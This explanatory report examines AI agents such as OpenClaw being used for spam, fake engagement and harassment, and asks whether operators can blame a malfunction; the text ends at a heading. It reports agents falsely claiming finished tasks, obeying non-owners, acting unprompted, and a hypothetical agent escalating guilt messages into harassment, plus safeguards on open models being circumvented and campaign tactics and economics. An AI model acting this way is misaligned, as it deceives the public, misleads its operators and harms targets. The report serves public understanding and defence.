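# AI agents used for spam, fake engagement and harassment, and whether the operator can blame a malfunction

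## What a consumer AI agent can do, and what platforms call inauthentic

An AI agent is a language model with tools, accounts and memory, which let it take actions as well as write text. The definition in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) stresses that an agent pursues complex goals by its own actions, with only limited human oversight. Companies use agents to write software and conduct business, and since early 2026 many people have run them at home to sort email, watch a calendar or do errands online. The same capabilities let an agent hold a social media account, post and reply around the clock, and research strangers, so people can also use one to spam, fake popularity or harass someone.

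An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it accounts and goals, and can stop it. If the agent does harm, the operator can make a malfunction claim, arguing that they are not to blame because the agent acted on its own. Such a claim can be true, but outsiders often have no easy way to check it. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of the matplotlib software library. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that an agent might well do this unprompted, but that prompting one to do it would be trivial.

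### The parts of an agent

OpenClaw, the program that made agents run at home popular, is free and open-source. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it under another name in November 2025 and renamed it OpenClaw on January 30, 2026. By early March it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. Version 2.0 of OpenClaw came out at the end of August with a simpler setup, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), so possible operators now include people who don't enjoy configuring software.

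OpenClaw doesn't contain a language model. It runs on the operator's computer or a rented server, and passes text between a model the operator chooses and everything else the agent interacts with. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them. Two of the agents used Claude Opus and four used Kimi K2.5. Anthropic runs Claude on its own machines, whereas Kimi's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run it privately.

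Tools turn the model's text into actions. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, an agent can run any command on its host computer, read and write files, use network services, and, once the operator has connected a channel, message anyone. It acts through accounts, such as an email address, a Discord login, or a profile on X. In early 2026 an agent could not easily get these accounts for itself. When Shapira and colleagues encouraged their agents to open email accounts, the agents needed a lot of human help.

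The model retains nothing from one session to the next, so OpenClaw keeps notes in ordinary text files and feeds them back to the model. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes a daily log and an optional file of longer-term facts and decisions. Login credentials and full transcripts are stored in a separate folder on the same machine.

A scheduler lets the agent act without waiting for a question. OpenClaw's *Automations* describes how the scheduler stores jobs, wakes the agent at the scheduled time, and sends the output to a chat channel, to another program, or nowhere.

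The last part is the configuration file, the standing text that defines what an agent is and how it should behave. In OpenClaw, this file is called SOUL.md, and the *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends filling it with tone, opinions, humour, boundaries and a default level of bluntness. A companion file, AGENTS.md, holds working rules. OpenClaw includes both files in the model's context in every normal session, so a sentence about being combative affects everything the agent writes afterwards, including replies to people the operator has never heard of.

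The agent can also rewrite these files. In OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, it is encouraged to do so as it learns and asked to tell the user about any change. After several months, the files may therefore describe a personality that no person wrote.

### One cycle, from waking to record

Suppose an operator connects an agent to an X account and asks it to handle mentions, which are other users' posts that name the account. One round goes roughly like this.

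1. The scheduler starts a job. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes the one that a new installation creates by default, a "Proactive check" every 30 minutes. Until the autumn of 2026 OpenClaw had a separate mechanism for this, the heartbeat.
2. OpenClaw assembles a prompt from the configuration file, the working rules, notes about the user, recent memory and the job's own instructions.
3. The model calls a tool that fetches new mentions. Strangers' words now sit in the same prompt as the operator's instructions.
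4. The model generates a next step. It can end the round silently, draft a reply and ask the operator for approval, or call the tool that posts.
5. If it calls that tool, the reply appears under the account's name and looks like any other post.
6. The agent writes what happened into the day's log, and the scheduler adds an entry to its run history. The next rounds draw on that log, so a quarrel that starts on Monday can continue on Tuesday.

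All six steps can run without a human present. Settings determine whether a human should be involved in the fourth, and the defaults lean towards caution. OpenClaw's default working rules, in *AGENTS.md*, list social mentions among the things to check a few times a day, but list emails, tweets and public posts among the actions to ask about first. The default *SOUL.md* also has the agent ask before taking public actions nobody requested. The default Proactive check reports to the agent's owner in a private message.

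These cautions are only text, though, so they work only if the model follows them. According to OpenClaw's documentation, commands on the host run without an approval prompt in the default setup for a single trusted operator. If the agent acts without asking first, often nothing else will stop it.

Operators can also let an agent act without asking each time. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* explains how to give an agent "permanent operating authority" over a whole programme of work, with a scope, triggers, points that need human approval, and rules for when to stop and ask. In its social media example, the owner reviews every post for the first 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval. The example also includes the rule "Never identify as AI in public-facing content". It is meant for a brand's marketing account and isn't malicious, but an operator who copies it will, after a month,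 have an agent that posts without review and is under instructions not to identify itself as AI.

Agents rarely used this freedom unprompted in the one close study available from early 2026. Shapira and colleagues found that people initiated most of their agents' actions, and that the agents very rarely used the scheduler to pursue goals of their own. The agents kept asking for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. This is some evidence against the idea that agents start feuds on their own. But the study covered only six agents, on models that have since been surpassed, and scheduled jobs often failed during the study until an OpenClaw upgrade on February 10.

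### Four parties, and what each can see

Three parties are involved besides the operator. The model provider trains or serves the model. The platform is the site or service where the agent acts, such as X, Reddit or GitHub. The target is the person an agent's harassment is about or is sent to.

| Party | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Accounts, configuration file, tools, schedule, the off switch | Files, logs, transcripts and run history on the machine |
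| Model provider | The model's training and refusals; access to its service | Each prompt, configuration file included, if the model runs on its servers |
| Platform | Whether the account exists and how far its posts travel | Posts, sign-up details, timing, connections to other accounts |
| Target | Blocking, reporting, answering in public | What the account publishes or sends |

The platform can remove the account and the target suffers the harm, but neither sees the prompt that led to the post. The operator has nearly all the evidence, and can edit or delete the files that would test their own claim of a malfunction. A model provider may hold an independent copy of the prompts and the configuration file sent with them, but it has no record of what an operator does with an open model run at home.

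Even the operator has an incomplete view of what an agent did. In several cases that Shapira and colleagues documented, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. A log in the agent's own words can suggest what to check, but the record of which tools ran is stronger evidence.

Another party is the maker of the agent software, which for OpenClaw is now a non-profit foundation. The maker writes the defaults and sample instructions but does not run anyone's agent. European law recognises this role. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the EU's AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers (who build a model into a product) and deployers (who use the product). They argue that agents widen the gaps in what these parties know about one another. They call the result a problem of "many hands", in which responsibility is so fragmented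 that disclosure by providers does not fix the fragmentation.

### What counts as inauthentic

Four kinds of misuse are common. Spam is unwanted bulk posting, usually to sell something or collect clicks. Fake engagement means likes, votes, follows, reviews or comments that don't come from the independent people they appear to come from. A fake persona is an account presented as belonging to an invented person, with a name, face and life story. Harassment is hostile conduct towards a particular person, such as repeated insults, threats or the publication of private details.

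Fake engagement and fake personas are forms of inauthentic activity, which misleads others about who or what is behind an account, or about how much real support something has. Spam is often inauthentic too, because spammers spread it over many accounts that pose as unconnected users. Harassment is not always inauthentic, because an agent can abuse someone under its operator's real name without hiding that it is automated.

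Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a narrower definition. Its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy covers complex deception by a network of accounts or pages under the same control that aims to deceive Meta or its users or to evade enforcement. Meta reserves the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for sophisticated versions in which adversarial actors use false identities. The policy applies regardless of content, so a ring of fake accounts that posts only true statements still breaks it. Meta also bars advertisers from using inauthentic accounts to mislead people about who they are or about the origin, popularity or purpose of their content. A fake persona misleads people about identity, and bought likes mislead them about popularity.

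The network definition does not cover one agent with one account. It also requires a goal of deceiving, so an operator can say that deception was never the aim and that the agent deceived people only because it malfunctioned. A separate rule leaves much less room for that defense. In a 2024 version of its account policy, Meta reserves the right to restrict or disable any account that someone creates or uses "by scripted or other inauthentic means". Read literally, this rule covers even a single agent that signs itself up, whatever anyone intended.

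Few platforms object to automation as such. A bot that posts earthquake alerts under a name and label that make its nature obvious misleads nobody, and platforms commonly allow such accounts if they follow the labelling rules. The problem arises when readers mistake a bot for a person. Older bots often gave themselves away by repeating stock phrases, but a language model writes a fresh reply each time, in whatever voice the configuration file sets, so readers depend more on the label. An honestly labelled bot that posts five hundred unwanted replies is still spamming, because a label only addresses deception.

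### Four levels of operator involvement

An operator can be involved in an agent's act to many degrees between ordering it and having nothing to do with it. If an agent posts a string of insults about a book reviewer, for example, its operator's part could be any of the following.

- Instructed: the operator told the agent to insult the reviewer.
- Tolerated: the operator saw the first insults in the log and let the agent carry on.
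- Careless: the operator gave the agent a belligerent configuration file, a public account and standing approval to post, then ignored it for a week.
- Unforeseeable: the operator gave the agent a polite configuration file and required approval for every post, but an unknown software fault sent the posts out anyway.

"The agent did it on its own" contradicts only the first of these. Nobody ordered the insults in the tolerated or careless case, so the operator can honestly make that claim in both. But the claim only covers where the particular act came from, and blame also depends on what the operator knew, what they had set up and whether they could have stopped it. The claim comes close to a full excuse only in the unforeseeable case.

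The level can change while an agent is running. Shapira and colleagues told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It answered the same messages repeatedly, though no one had requested this, because no one had specified when to stop. The researchers refined the instruction over several days, eventually restricting the agent to unread mail. If an operator had noticed the duplicates and let them continue, the behavior would have moved from careless to tolerated, even though the instruction hadn't changed.

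It is harder to distinguish carelessness from an outcome the operator could not have foreseen. In February 2026 a computer science student said that he had set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms made for agents. He later discovered that, without being asked, it had created a dating profile for him and was screening matches. But an instruction to explore and join platforms is broad, and an unexpected sign-up is one of the likelier results. OpenClaw's advice on standing orders is to avoid granting such broad authority on the first day and to read the logs every week. An operator who followed neither recommendation would find it harder to call the outcome unforeseeable.

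Sometimes the instruction comes from a stranger. OpenClaw describes most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", and the agents in the laboratory study at times obeyed people who were not their owners. In such cases the operator gave no order, but the agent did not act unprompted either. The operator's share of the blame depends largely on who they allowed to message the agent and what the agent could do in response.

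## How agents are used for spam and fake engagement

Spam and fake engagement are much older than language models, and until recently they came mainly from scripted bots and human farms. Scripted bots are programs that repeat fixed actions, such as pasting the same advert under every post with a certain hashtag. They are cheap but easy to spot. Human farms pay people to run fake accounts by hand, which makes the accounts convincing but expensive to run. Swed and Giemza's *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns* describes a farm in St. Petersburg where hundreds of workers ran bots and fake accounts during the 2016 US election campaign.

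An agent could in principle write like a paid worker at a cost closer to that of a script. The best evidence on how close anyone has come to this is about states and commercial influence firms, because platforms and intelligence agencies investigate them. Much less is known about ordinary users.

### The stages of a campaign

A campaign first needs accounts. Scripts can fill in sign-up forms in bulk, but platforms catch many of the accounts they create. A Meta representative told Canadian parliamentarians that the company often removed fake accounts within minutes of their creation (testimony published by openparliament.ca). Many operators therefore buy accounts from specialists. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes scam operations in which one group makes accounts and another uses them.

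An agent could take over the sign-ups, but the evidence that agents do so is mixed. Shapira and colleagues' agents could not easily open even email accounts. The contractor Two Six Technologies found in *More Sophistication, Less Slop* that Russian and Chinese influence actors on X were reusing old accounts and not widely using agents to create new ones. Either they lacked the skills to deploy agents or X's defences worked. The number of active fake accounts for each country fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 from 2024 to 2026, with no major increase.

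Each account then needs a persona. Michigan Public (2024) reported that influence operations had used OpenAI's tools to make up names and biographies for fake accounts. Two years later, Meta found a Russian network whose invented people had matching AI-made photos and videos, along with biographies and research articles to back up their stories. None of this requires an agent, since a person can generate the material with a chatbot and upload it.

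An agent can keep a fake account in character for months without a worker taking notes, because its configuration file holds the persona and its memory holds past statements. It's unclear how many campaigns rely on this. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas, according to a podcast discussion on Lawfare. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) is more cautious, saying that GoLaxy "seems to be" using generative AI for operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The leaked documents may describe what the company hoped to do rather than what it has done.

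Writing the posts was the first stage that language models made easy, and a chatbot is enough for this stage too. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes banning a cluster of accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to write posts for a covert campaign against data centres in the United States. An agent also publishes the posts on a schedule, without anyone operating it. Easier writing has not increased output for every actor. Two Six Technologies found that Russian and Chinese accounts on X halved their output between 2024 and 2026, and that their original posts did not get longer.

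Agents make the most difference in replies. A script can react to a keyword but can't understand the post it is answering, so its replies are repetitive. That repetition used to help researchers and platforms spot coordinated accounts, as The Regulatory Review notes in *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026). Click farm workers can read a post and respond to it, but each reply takes a few minutes of paid time. A language model can write a relevant reply to each of a thousand different posts for very little money.

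Meta found a commercial network in Israel using AI to fake engagement. The network had connected an AI service to clusters of automated accounts, which wrote relevant comments under the posts of its main accounts. The comments made the main accounts look popular, which helped their posts reach more people. The operators called this method "Mother-Child".

In the last stage, operators of scripts and farms look at what got a response and change their instructions. An agent can do this itself, since its log includes the likes and replies from earlier rounds. There is some evidence of models making tactical decisions. Anthropic described a for-hire operation in 2025 that used Claude to decide when about a hundred accounts should like, share or comment on other people's posts. There is much less public evidence of agents improving a campaign over weeks without human help. Influence firms still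 depend on people. The Citizen Lab's *Research Note* (2026) on the Israeli company BlackCore describes a training programme for government employees in Angola, which included launching a supervised influence operation.

Automatic adjustment also makes it harder to say who is responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an agent told to stop customers from cancelling a service. The agent finds that messages designed to cause guilt reduce cancellations, and escalates until the messages amount to harassment. Nobody ordered the harassment, but the operator set the goal and let the agent choose how to pursue it. The operator tolerated the harassment if they read the messages and did nothing, and was probably careless if they never looked.

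### The New York Times investigation

On September 18, 2026, *The New York Times* reported on several campaigns by groups in China, Iran and Israel in which agents handled most of these stages. US officials and researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed actors and the Israeli ones to two private companies. According to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), the groups used freely available Chinese models and deployed hundreds of agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents set up networks of fake accounts, filled them with posts about politics and current events, and coordinated messages between them. Officials and researchers called this one of the first known cases of agents on Chinese models running nearly an entire influence campaign, and described the campaigns as relatively crude.

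The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities. They posted memes, criticised Republicans and tagged journalists and politicians, and nearly 80,000 accounts followed them in the first half of 2026. This is probably the network whose removal Meta announced in August. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) gives almost the same follower count, 79,400, for a network of four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. The operators also proposed collaborations to prominent politicians and news outlets, without success. Meta judged the engagement "meaningful but limited".

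If the two networks are the same, it had a fairly large audience for its size, averaging at least 2,500 followers per Instagram account. But Meta described a smaller role for AI than the officials who spoke to the *Times* did. It said that the operators used AI to create some of the content, not that agents ran everything. Axios did not find the tactics especially novel. Much less is known about the Chinese campaign. Officials said that it experimented with the same approach, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026).

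The provider of a hosted model may notice a campaign before the first post appears. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Nine were influence operations, some with hundreds of accounts made to look like ordinary people's, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station. When an operator runs an open model on private hardware, no provider is there to notice the campaign. US officials told the *Times* that developers had also modified the open models to get around safeguards.

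In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

### IntelEye's 10,000 accounts

One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. The Jerusalem Post's *China, Iran, Israeli groups weaponize AI* (2026) reports that its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave control of them to autonomous agents running on DeepSeek, a Chinese open model. Only about 1,000 of the accounts were operational. The agents used them to comment on posts to boost engagement, and Sellek said they were not very successful.

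According to the investigation, IntelEye ran the accounts to manipulate political discussion ahead of Israel's elections, with content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Sellek said that the company "does not operate influence campaigns" and that the work was defensive research, meant to show how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to improve detection. Meta said it had found and removed most of the accounts, which it described as a coordinated effort to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms.

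Posting on both sides of an election fits a test better than a campaign for one candidate. But it would also fit a company building up accounts for later use or preparing a demonstration for clients, so it is weak evidence of a test. A research plan written before the purchase or a warning to the platforms would help IntelEye's case. Sellek acknowledged to the *Times* that the company should have told the platforms about the testing.

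IntelEye accepts that it bought the accounts and gave the agents control, and it does not claim that the agents malfunctioned or acted on their own. In the terms used earlier, the commenting was instructed, and the dispute is over whether IntelEye had a good reason for it. Whether or not it did, people who read the comments were misled about who was speaking.

### What a working account costs and what it earns

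If only one bought account in ten works, each working account costs ten times the purchase price. IntelEye's price is not public, but at an assumed 50 cents each, 10,000 accounts would cost $5,000, or $5 for each of the 1,000 that worked.

A simple formula shows how this affects the business. The expected return from one working account is

E = n × (q × v − c) − p / w

where n is the number of comments the account posts before the platform removes it, q is the chance that a comment brings the response the operator wants, v is what that response is worth, c is the cost of producing a comment, p is the purchase price of an account, and w is the share of bought accounts that work.

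The table applies the formula to a small advertising campaign. All its figures are assumptions except w, which is one in ten, as at IntelEye. An account costs 50 cents and each new customer is worth $1. The human farm and the agent each post 500 comments per account, and one comment in a hundred brings a customer. The script posts 100 comments per account before removal, and one in a thousand brings a customer. A comment costs 10 cents from a worker, a fifth of a cent from an agent and almost nothing from a script.

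| Per working account | Human farm | Scripted bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, n × q × v | $5.00 | $0.10 | $5.00 |
| Cost of comments, n × c | $50.00 | about $0 | $1.00 |
| Cost of the account, p / w | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Expected return, E | −$50.00 | −$4.90 | −$1.00 |

Agents change c the most, cutting the cost of the comments from $50 with the human farm to $1. They also raise q compared with the script, because a relevant reply is more likely to get a response. The agent still loses a dollar on each working account, because nine of every ten accounts bought don't work. With the other figures unchanged, it would break even if one account in eight worked. If readers responded half as often, the loss would grow to $3.50.

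Real human farms survive because their clients pay far more than the cent per comment assumed here. A full calculation would also include salaries, equipment and the time it takes to set up the agents. Still, the formula helps explain how IntelEye could produce comments very cheaply and gain little from them. By Sellek's account, both w and q were low. Platforms strongly influence w and n, and readers largely determine q, so cheaper text doesn't guarantee a profit.

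This arithmetic mostly doesn't apply in two cases. A person who attaches an agent to an account they already own pays nothing for accounts, so in the example they would make $4, but they risk losing an account that may be worth more to them. In harassment, the only response the operator wants may be for the target to see the message, which makes q close to one. A single account is then enough, so the poor survival of bought accounts does little to protect the target.

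### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The value of q depends partly on whether readers mistake an AI-written comment for a person's. The best-known field evidence comes from University of Zurich researchers, who tested this on Reddit's r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025. The forum has millions of members, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. They award a "delta" to comments that change their view, which gives researchers a public measure of persuasion that most forums lack.

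The team posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary members, without telling the members or the volunteer moderators. The comments came in three randomly assigned versions. For the generic version, the model received only the post it was answering. For the personalised version, it also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's Reddit history. For the third version, the team used a model trained on comments that had previously earned deltas on the forum.

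The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that personalised comments earned deltas about 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%. Human commenters earned them about 3% of the time. The paper also reports that members never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

This is fairly strong evidence that AI-written comments could pass in an ordinary discussion, even with 2024 models. It is weaker than a direct test, because nobody asked the members to judge which comments came from a machine. The forum also forbids members to accuse each other of arguing in bad faith, so some may have suspected something and kept quiet. The researchers said they checked every comment before it went up, so this was not an unsupervised agent. The comparison with people also needs care, because the 3% covers everyone who commented, including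 those who made little effort.

A platform can still detect accounts that fool its members. Reddit said afterwards that it had detected many of the accounts. Meta likewise says that it found its 2026 networks through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, which can expose an account even when its comments are persuasive.

The experiment caused an outcry when the moderators made it public in April 2025. The members had not agreed to take part, and the forum bans undisclosed AI-written comments. In some comments, the AI posed as invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The moderators also objected that the team had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the university's ethics committee again. The committee had advised the researchers to inform participants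 as fully as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

The researchers replied that members would have behaved differently had they known, and that society needed to learn about this kind of manipulation before malicious actors used it. IntelEye's defence is similar. The Zurich team had a prepared design, an ethics review and a draft of its results, so it was almost certainly doing research, but it still deceived the members. Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

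### Ordinary users

An ordinary user most likely has one agent and a handful of accounts. The obvious uses are commenting under popular posts to gain followers, recommending the operator's product wherever the subject comes up, and posting fake reviews. Someone with OpenClaw, an open model and an account has what they need for all three.

Evidence that many people use agents this way is harder to find. For product promotion, the nearest documented case is a spam operation that OpenAI disrupted in June 2025 and attributed to a commercial marketing company, as GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reported. The operation used a language model, but not necessarily an agent.

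Fake reviews were bought and sold long before AI, and a US federal rule has banned them since 2024. That year, The Transparency Company, which makes software to detect fake reviews, examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. It concluded that nearly 14% were probably fake and that 2.3 million were partly or wholly AI-written. These are estimates from detection software, and some of the AI-written reviews may be real ones that customers tidied up with a chatbot. The figures also don't distinguish reviews posted by agents from those pasted in by people.

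Agents are best suited to running reply bots, but the evidence on who runs these bots is mostly indirect. The Israeli networks show that automated commenting works technically, and the Zurich experiment shows that readers may accept the comments. A hobbyist can probably do the same on a small scale. There is less reason to think hobbyists can run thousands of accounts, since a company that bought 10,000 got only a tenth of them working. Two Six Technologies thought that even state-backed actors might lack the skills to have agents create accounts, although simpler software such as OpenClaw 2.0 may be making this easier.

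A malfunction claim is also more plausible when the misuse is small-scale. Someone who buys a thousand accounts and gives each a false name can hardly claim that the agent came up with the deception. But an operator with one account may have told an agent only to "get more people interested in my shop", then found that it had posted 300 unwanted replies or reviewed the shop while posing as a delighted customer. Chocron and colleagues list overbroad objectives and faulty stopping conditions among the reasons a well-meaning operator's agent can end up spamming people. The same 300 replies could also come from an operator who asked for them.

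## What platforms have counted, and what the counts leave out

No platform appears to have published how many accounts ordinary people's agents run. Platforms mostly publish the number of accounts they have removed. Those numbers are large, but they include accounts run by agents, simpler bots and people without separating them, and the companies rarely explain how they counted.

### Reddit, Digg and X

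In March 2026 Reddit said it was removing an average of 100,000 spam and bot accounts a day. It gave the number when it announced labels for automated accounts and human checks for suspicious ones. The average covers every account Reddit classed as spam or a bot, so it includes accounts run by people who paste adverts by hand and by scripts that don't use a language model. It leaves out any agent Reddit didn't detect.

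Digg, a site where users post links and vote on them, closed its public beta the same month, after banning tens of thousands of accounts. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said AI agents and other automated accounts had made the votes untrustworthy, but he also blamed the closure on the pull of established competitors. It is hard to tell from the bans how many of the accounts were agents, because voting requires no writing and a plain script can do it as well as a language model can.

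X has published the count that comes closest to covering ordinary agents. It removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July 2026, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Nikita Bier, X's head of product, objected to "using AI to programmatically engage with users without a human in the loop". That description fits both an OpenClaw agent with standing approval to post and a much simpler program that sends each new post to a model and posts the reply, with no memory, schedule or other tools.

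X didn't say over what period it had removed the 42,000 or how it had recognised them. Montti (2026) reported in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* that X was in the middle of a campaign against chatbots and posted live updates on it for 24 hours, so the total probably changed quickly. One user who welcomed the removals complained of automated replies even from accounts that used automation only occasionally. Any total depends on whether the platform counts such accounts as bots, for example when a person writes most of their own posts but lets an agent answer strangers at night.

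A month later, on August 27, X announced a bigger find, a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. It said 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy, arguing among other things that data centres push up household electricity bills. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that X gave no further detail about who ran the accounts, how many people they had reached, or what the rest of the farm was doing.

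Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in the screenshots X had published. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that the search returned 90 posts, all from January, and that Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with zero engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views.

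Linvill's search is the only outside check on any of these announcements. The accounts he found had been inactive for about seven months when X announced them, and he concluded that no real people had seen their posts about data centres. He searched for only one hashtag, so the rest of the 200 may have reached more people. There is also no public evidence that agents ran the accounts. Most of the posts were links, some carried AI-generated cartoons, and a script could have published both.

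X's figure of 200,000 accounts for the farm is also hard to reconcile with Two Six Technologies' estimate of 5,000 to 11,000 active fake accounts per country, though both could be right. Two Six was counting active accounts in influence campaigns, while X's figure may include accounts that had already been suspended, had never posted or were used to sell something.

### Facebook's billion fake accounts

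Facebook's figures are much larger and go back much further. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it had acted on about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. That is roughly 12 million a day, or 120 times Reddit's average. The two companies count different things, so the ratio doesn't mean that Facebook has 120 times as many bots.

Meta's definition of a fake account covers accounts made to break the rules, many of which spammers use for profit, but also personal profiles set up for a business or a pet. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* leaves out the millions of sign-ups that the company blocks every day before an account exists. If Meta gets better at blocking, its count of removals can fall even though just as many people are trying to make fake accounts.

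Meta also estimates what share of Facebook's users are fake. According to its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025, fake accounts made up about 4% of worldwide daily active people on Facebook in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. Social Media Today gives 3% and 4% for the first two quarters of 2025.

| Quarter of 2025 | Fake accounts acted on | Estimated fake share of Facebook users |
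|---|---|---|
| First | about 1.0 billion | 3% |
| Second | 687 million | 4% |
| Third | 692 million | 4% |
| Fourth | 1.1 billion | 5% |

Meta gave rounded totals for three of these quarters. The figure for the first quarter is the result of subtracting those three from the year's total of 3.5 billion, which PPC Land reported in *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*.

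Removals and the estimated share did not rise and fall together. Removals fell by about a third from the first quarter to the second, while the estimated share rose. The first and last quarters had similar removals but shares of 3% and 5%. Changes in measurement may explain some of this. The 3% was a share of monthly users, while the later figures are shares of daily users, and in the fourth quarter Meta changed how it estimates violating accounts. Because the estimates are rounded to a whole percentage point, a small change in method could produce most of the apparent rise.

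The 5% figure is for the end of 2025, and Meta has since published data for the first half of 2026. According to the summary of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violating content stayed about as common as before in most areas. It lists nudity and violent content as exceptions, but not fake accounts.

The longer series shows no sign that language models drove the totals. PPC Land took its annual figures from an analysis by VAB, a video advertising trade body that competes with Meta for advertisers' money, though the underlying data are Meta's. Facebook acted on 6.5 billion fake accounts in 2019, or 2.7 times its average number of monthly users that year. Scripts were already creating accounts by the billion then, long before people could run AI agents at home. The total fell to 2.62 billion in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out, then rose to 4.33 billion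 in 2024 and fell again in 2025.

Meta told the UK committee that its systems had found 99.9% of the fourth quarter's fake accounts before any user reported them. That is a percentage of the accounts Meta acted on, not of all fake accounts. It leaves out convincing fakes that neither Meta nor any user noticed, so Meta could miss ten million of these and still report 99.9%.

Someone who connects a consumer agent to their own Facebook profile hasn't created a fake account. The name is real, the profile may be ten years old, and the person probably still uses it. Meta's rules may let it disable the account for scripted use, but the account doesn't obviously belong in the 5% estimated to be fake. The best-known estimate of fake accounts could therefore largely omit the people most likely to run one agent on one account.

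### The networks Meta described in August 2026

Removal counts in the billions don't show how any one account worked. Meta publishes descriptions of selected networks to provide that detail. Its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) for the second half of the year mostly covers investigations from the first half and includes two very large networks.

The first network had more than 500,000 accounts and Pages. Its operators filled Facebook groups with AI-generated or altered images, often of celebrities or with emotional religious and political themes, to get people to click and comment. They messaged anyone who responded about a prize, moved off Facebook to ask for personal details, and then demanded a fee to release the prize. Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria. A small number of devices controlled a very large number of accounts, and the posts contained coded strings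 that Meta believes the operators used to track the campaign.

AI made the bait and software distributed it, but nothing in Meta's description requires an agent. A person could generate the images in bulk, load them into a posting script and leave human scammers to deal with anyone who replied. Meta found that scammers now use AI at every stage of their work but haven't automated the whole process, because setting up accounts to receive money and laundering the proceeds still need people.

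The second network was larger and probably used even less AI. It consisted of about 575,000 Facebook accounts, mass-produced mainly in Pakistan, which did almost nothing. Meta thinks someone was storing them until they looked old enough to be useful, perhaps to sell them. Meta found them partly through their Hindi names, which a program had put together without regard to the language. Some were unpronounceable strings of repeated consonants. A language model could easily have invented plausible Hindi names, so it seems a crude script generated these.

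Meta's nine case studies of influence campaigns involve far fewer accounts, about 1,600 on Facebook and Instagram combined. Four fifths of those belonged to the Israeli commercial network with the AI-written comments. Every influence network in the report used generative AI, but some used it for little more than making a profile picture.

The number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to its reach. The Iran-linked network drew about 79,400 followers with only 35 accounts. Meta estimated its reach as "moderate", and state-backed campaigns usually manage less, according to Axios. The Russian network was of similar size, used AI personas posing as experts, with matching photos and videos, and spent about $6,400 on adverts, yet its Pages and its Instagram accounts had only about 200 followers each.

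Meta describes a shift from using AI as a tool for making content to embedding it in automated systems, which can produce, adapt and distribute posts with little human involvement in each one. Its main example is the Israeli network. But Meta says it has "not yet seen these capabilities deployed extensively at scale by threat actors", where "these capabilities" refers to agents that plan, carry out several steps and adjust to feedback on their own.

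That is the most direct statement from any large platform on how common agents are. It deserves some weight because Meta can see more than outside researchers can and has a commercial reason to make the threat sound serious, since it presents its own AI as part of the defence. But Meta also has a reason to sound in control. It made the statement in August, weeks before *The New York Times* reported on campaigns in which agents did nearly everything, and the statement doesn't rule out small-scale use of agents.

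Meta's report concerns "threat actors", meaning scammers, spies and propagandists. Meta says the report's section on AI and security covers hostile uses of AI rather than unintended behaviour. The section would therefore leave out a shopkeeper whose agent posts 300 unwanted replies by mistake, even if Meta had noticed every reply.

### What the model providers add

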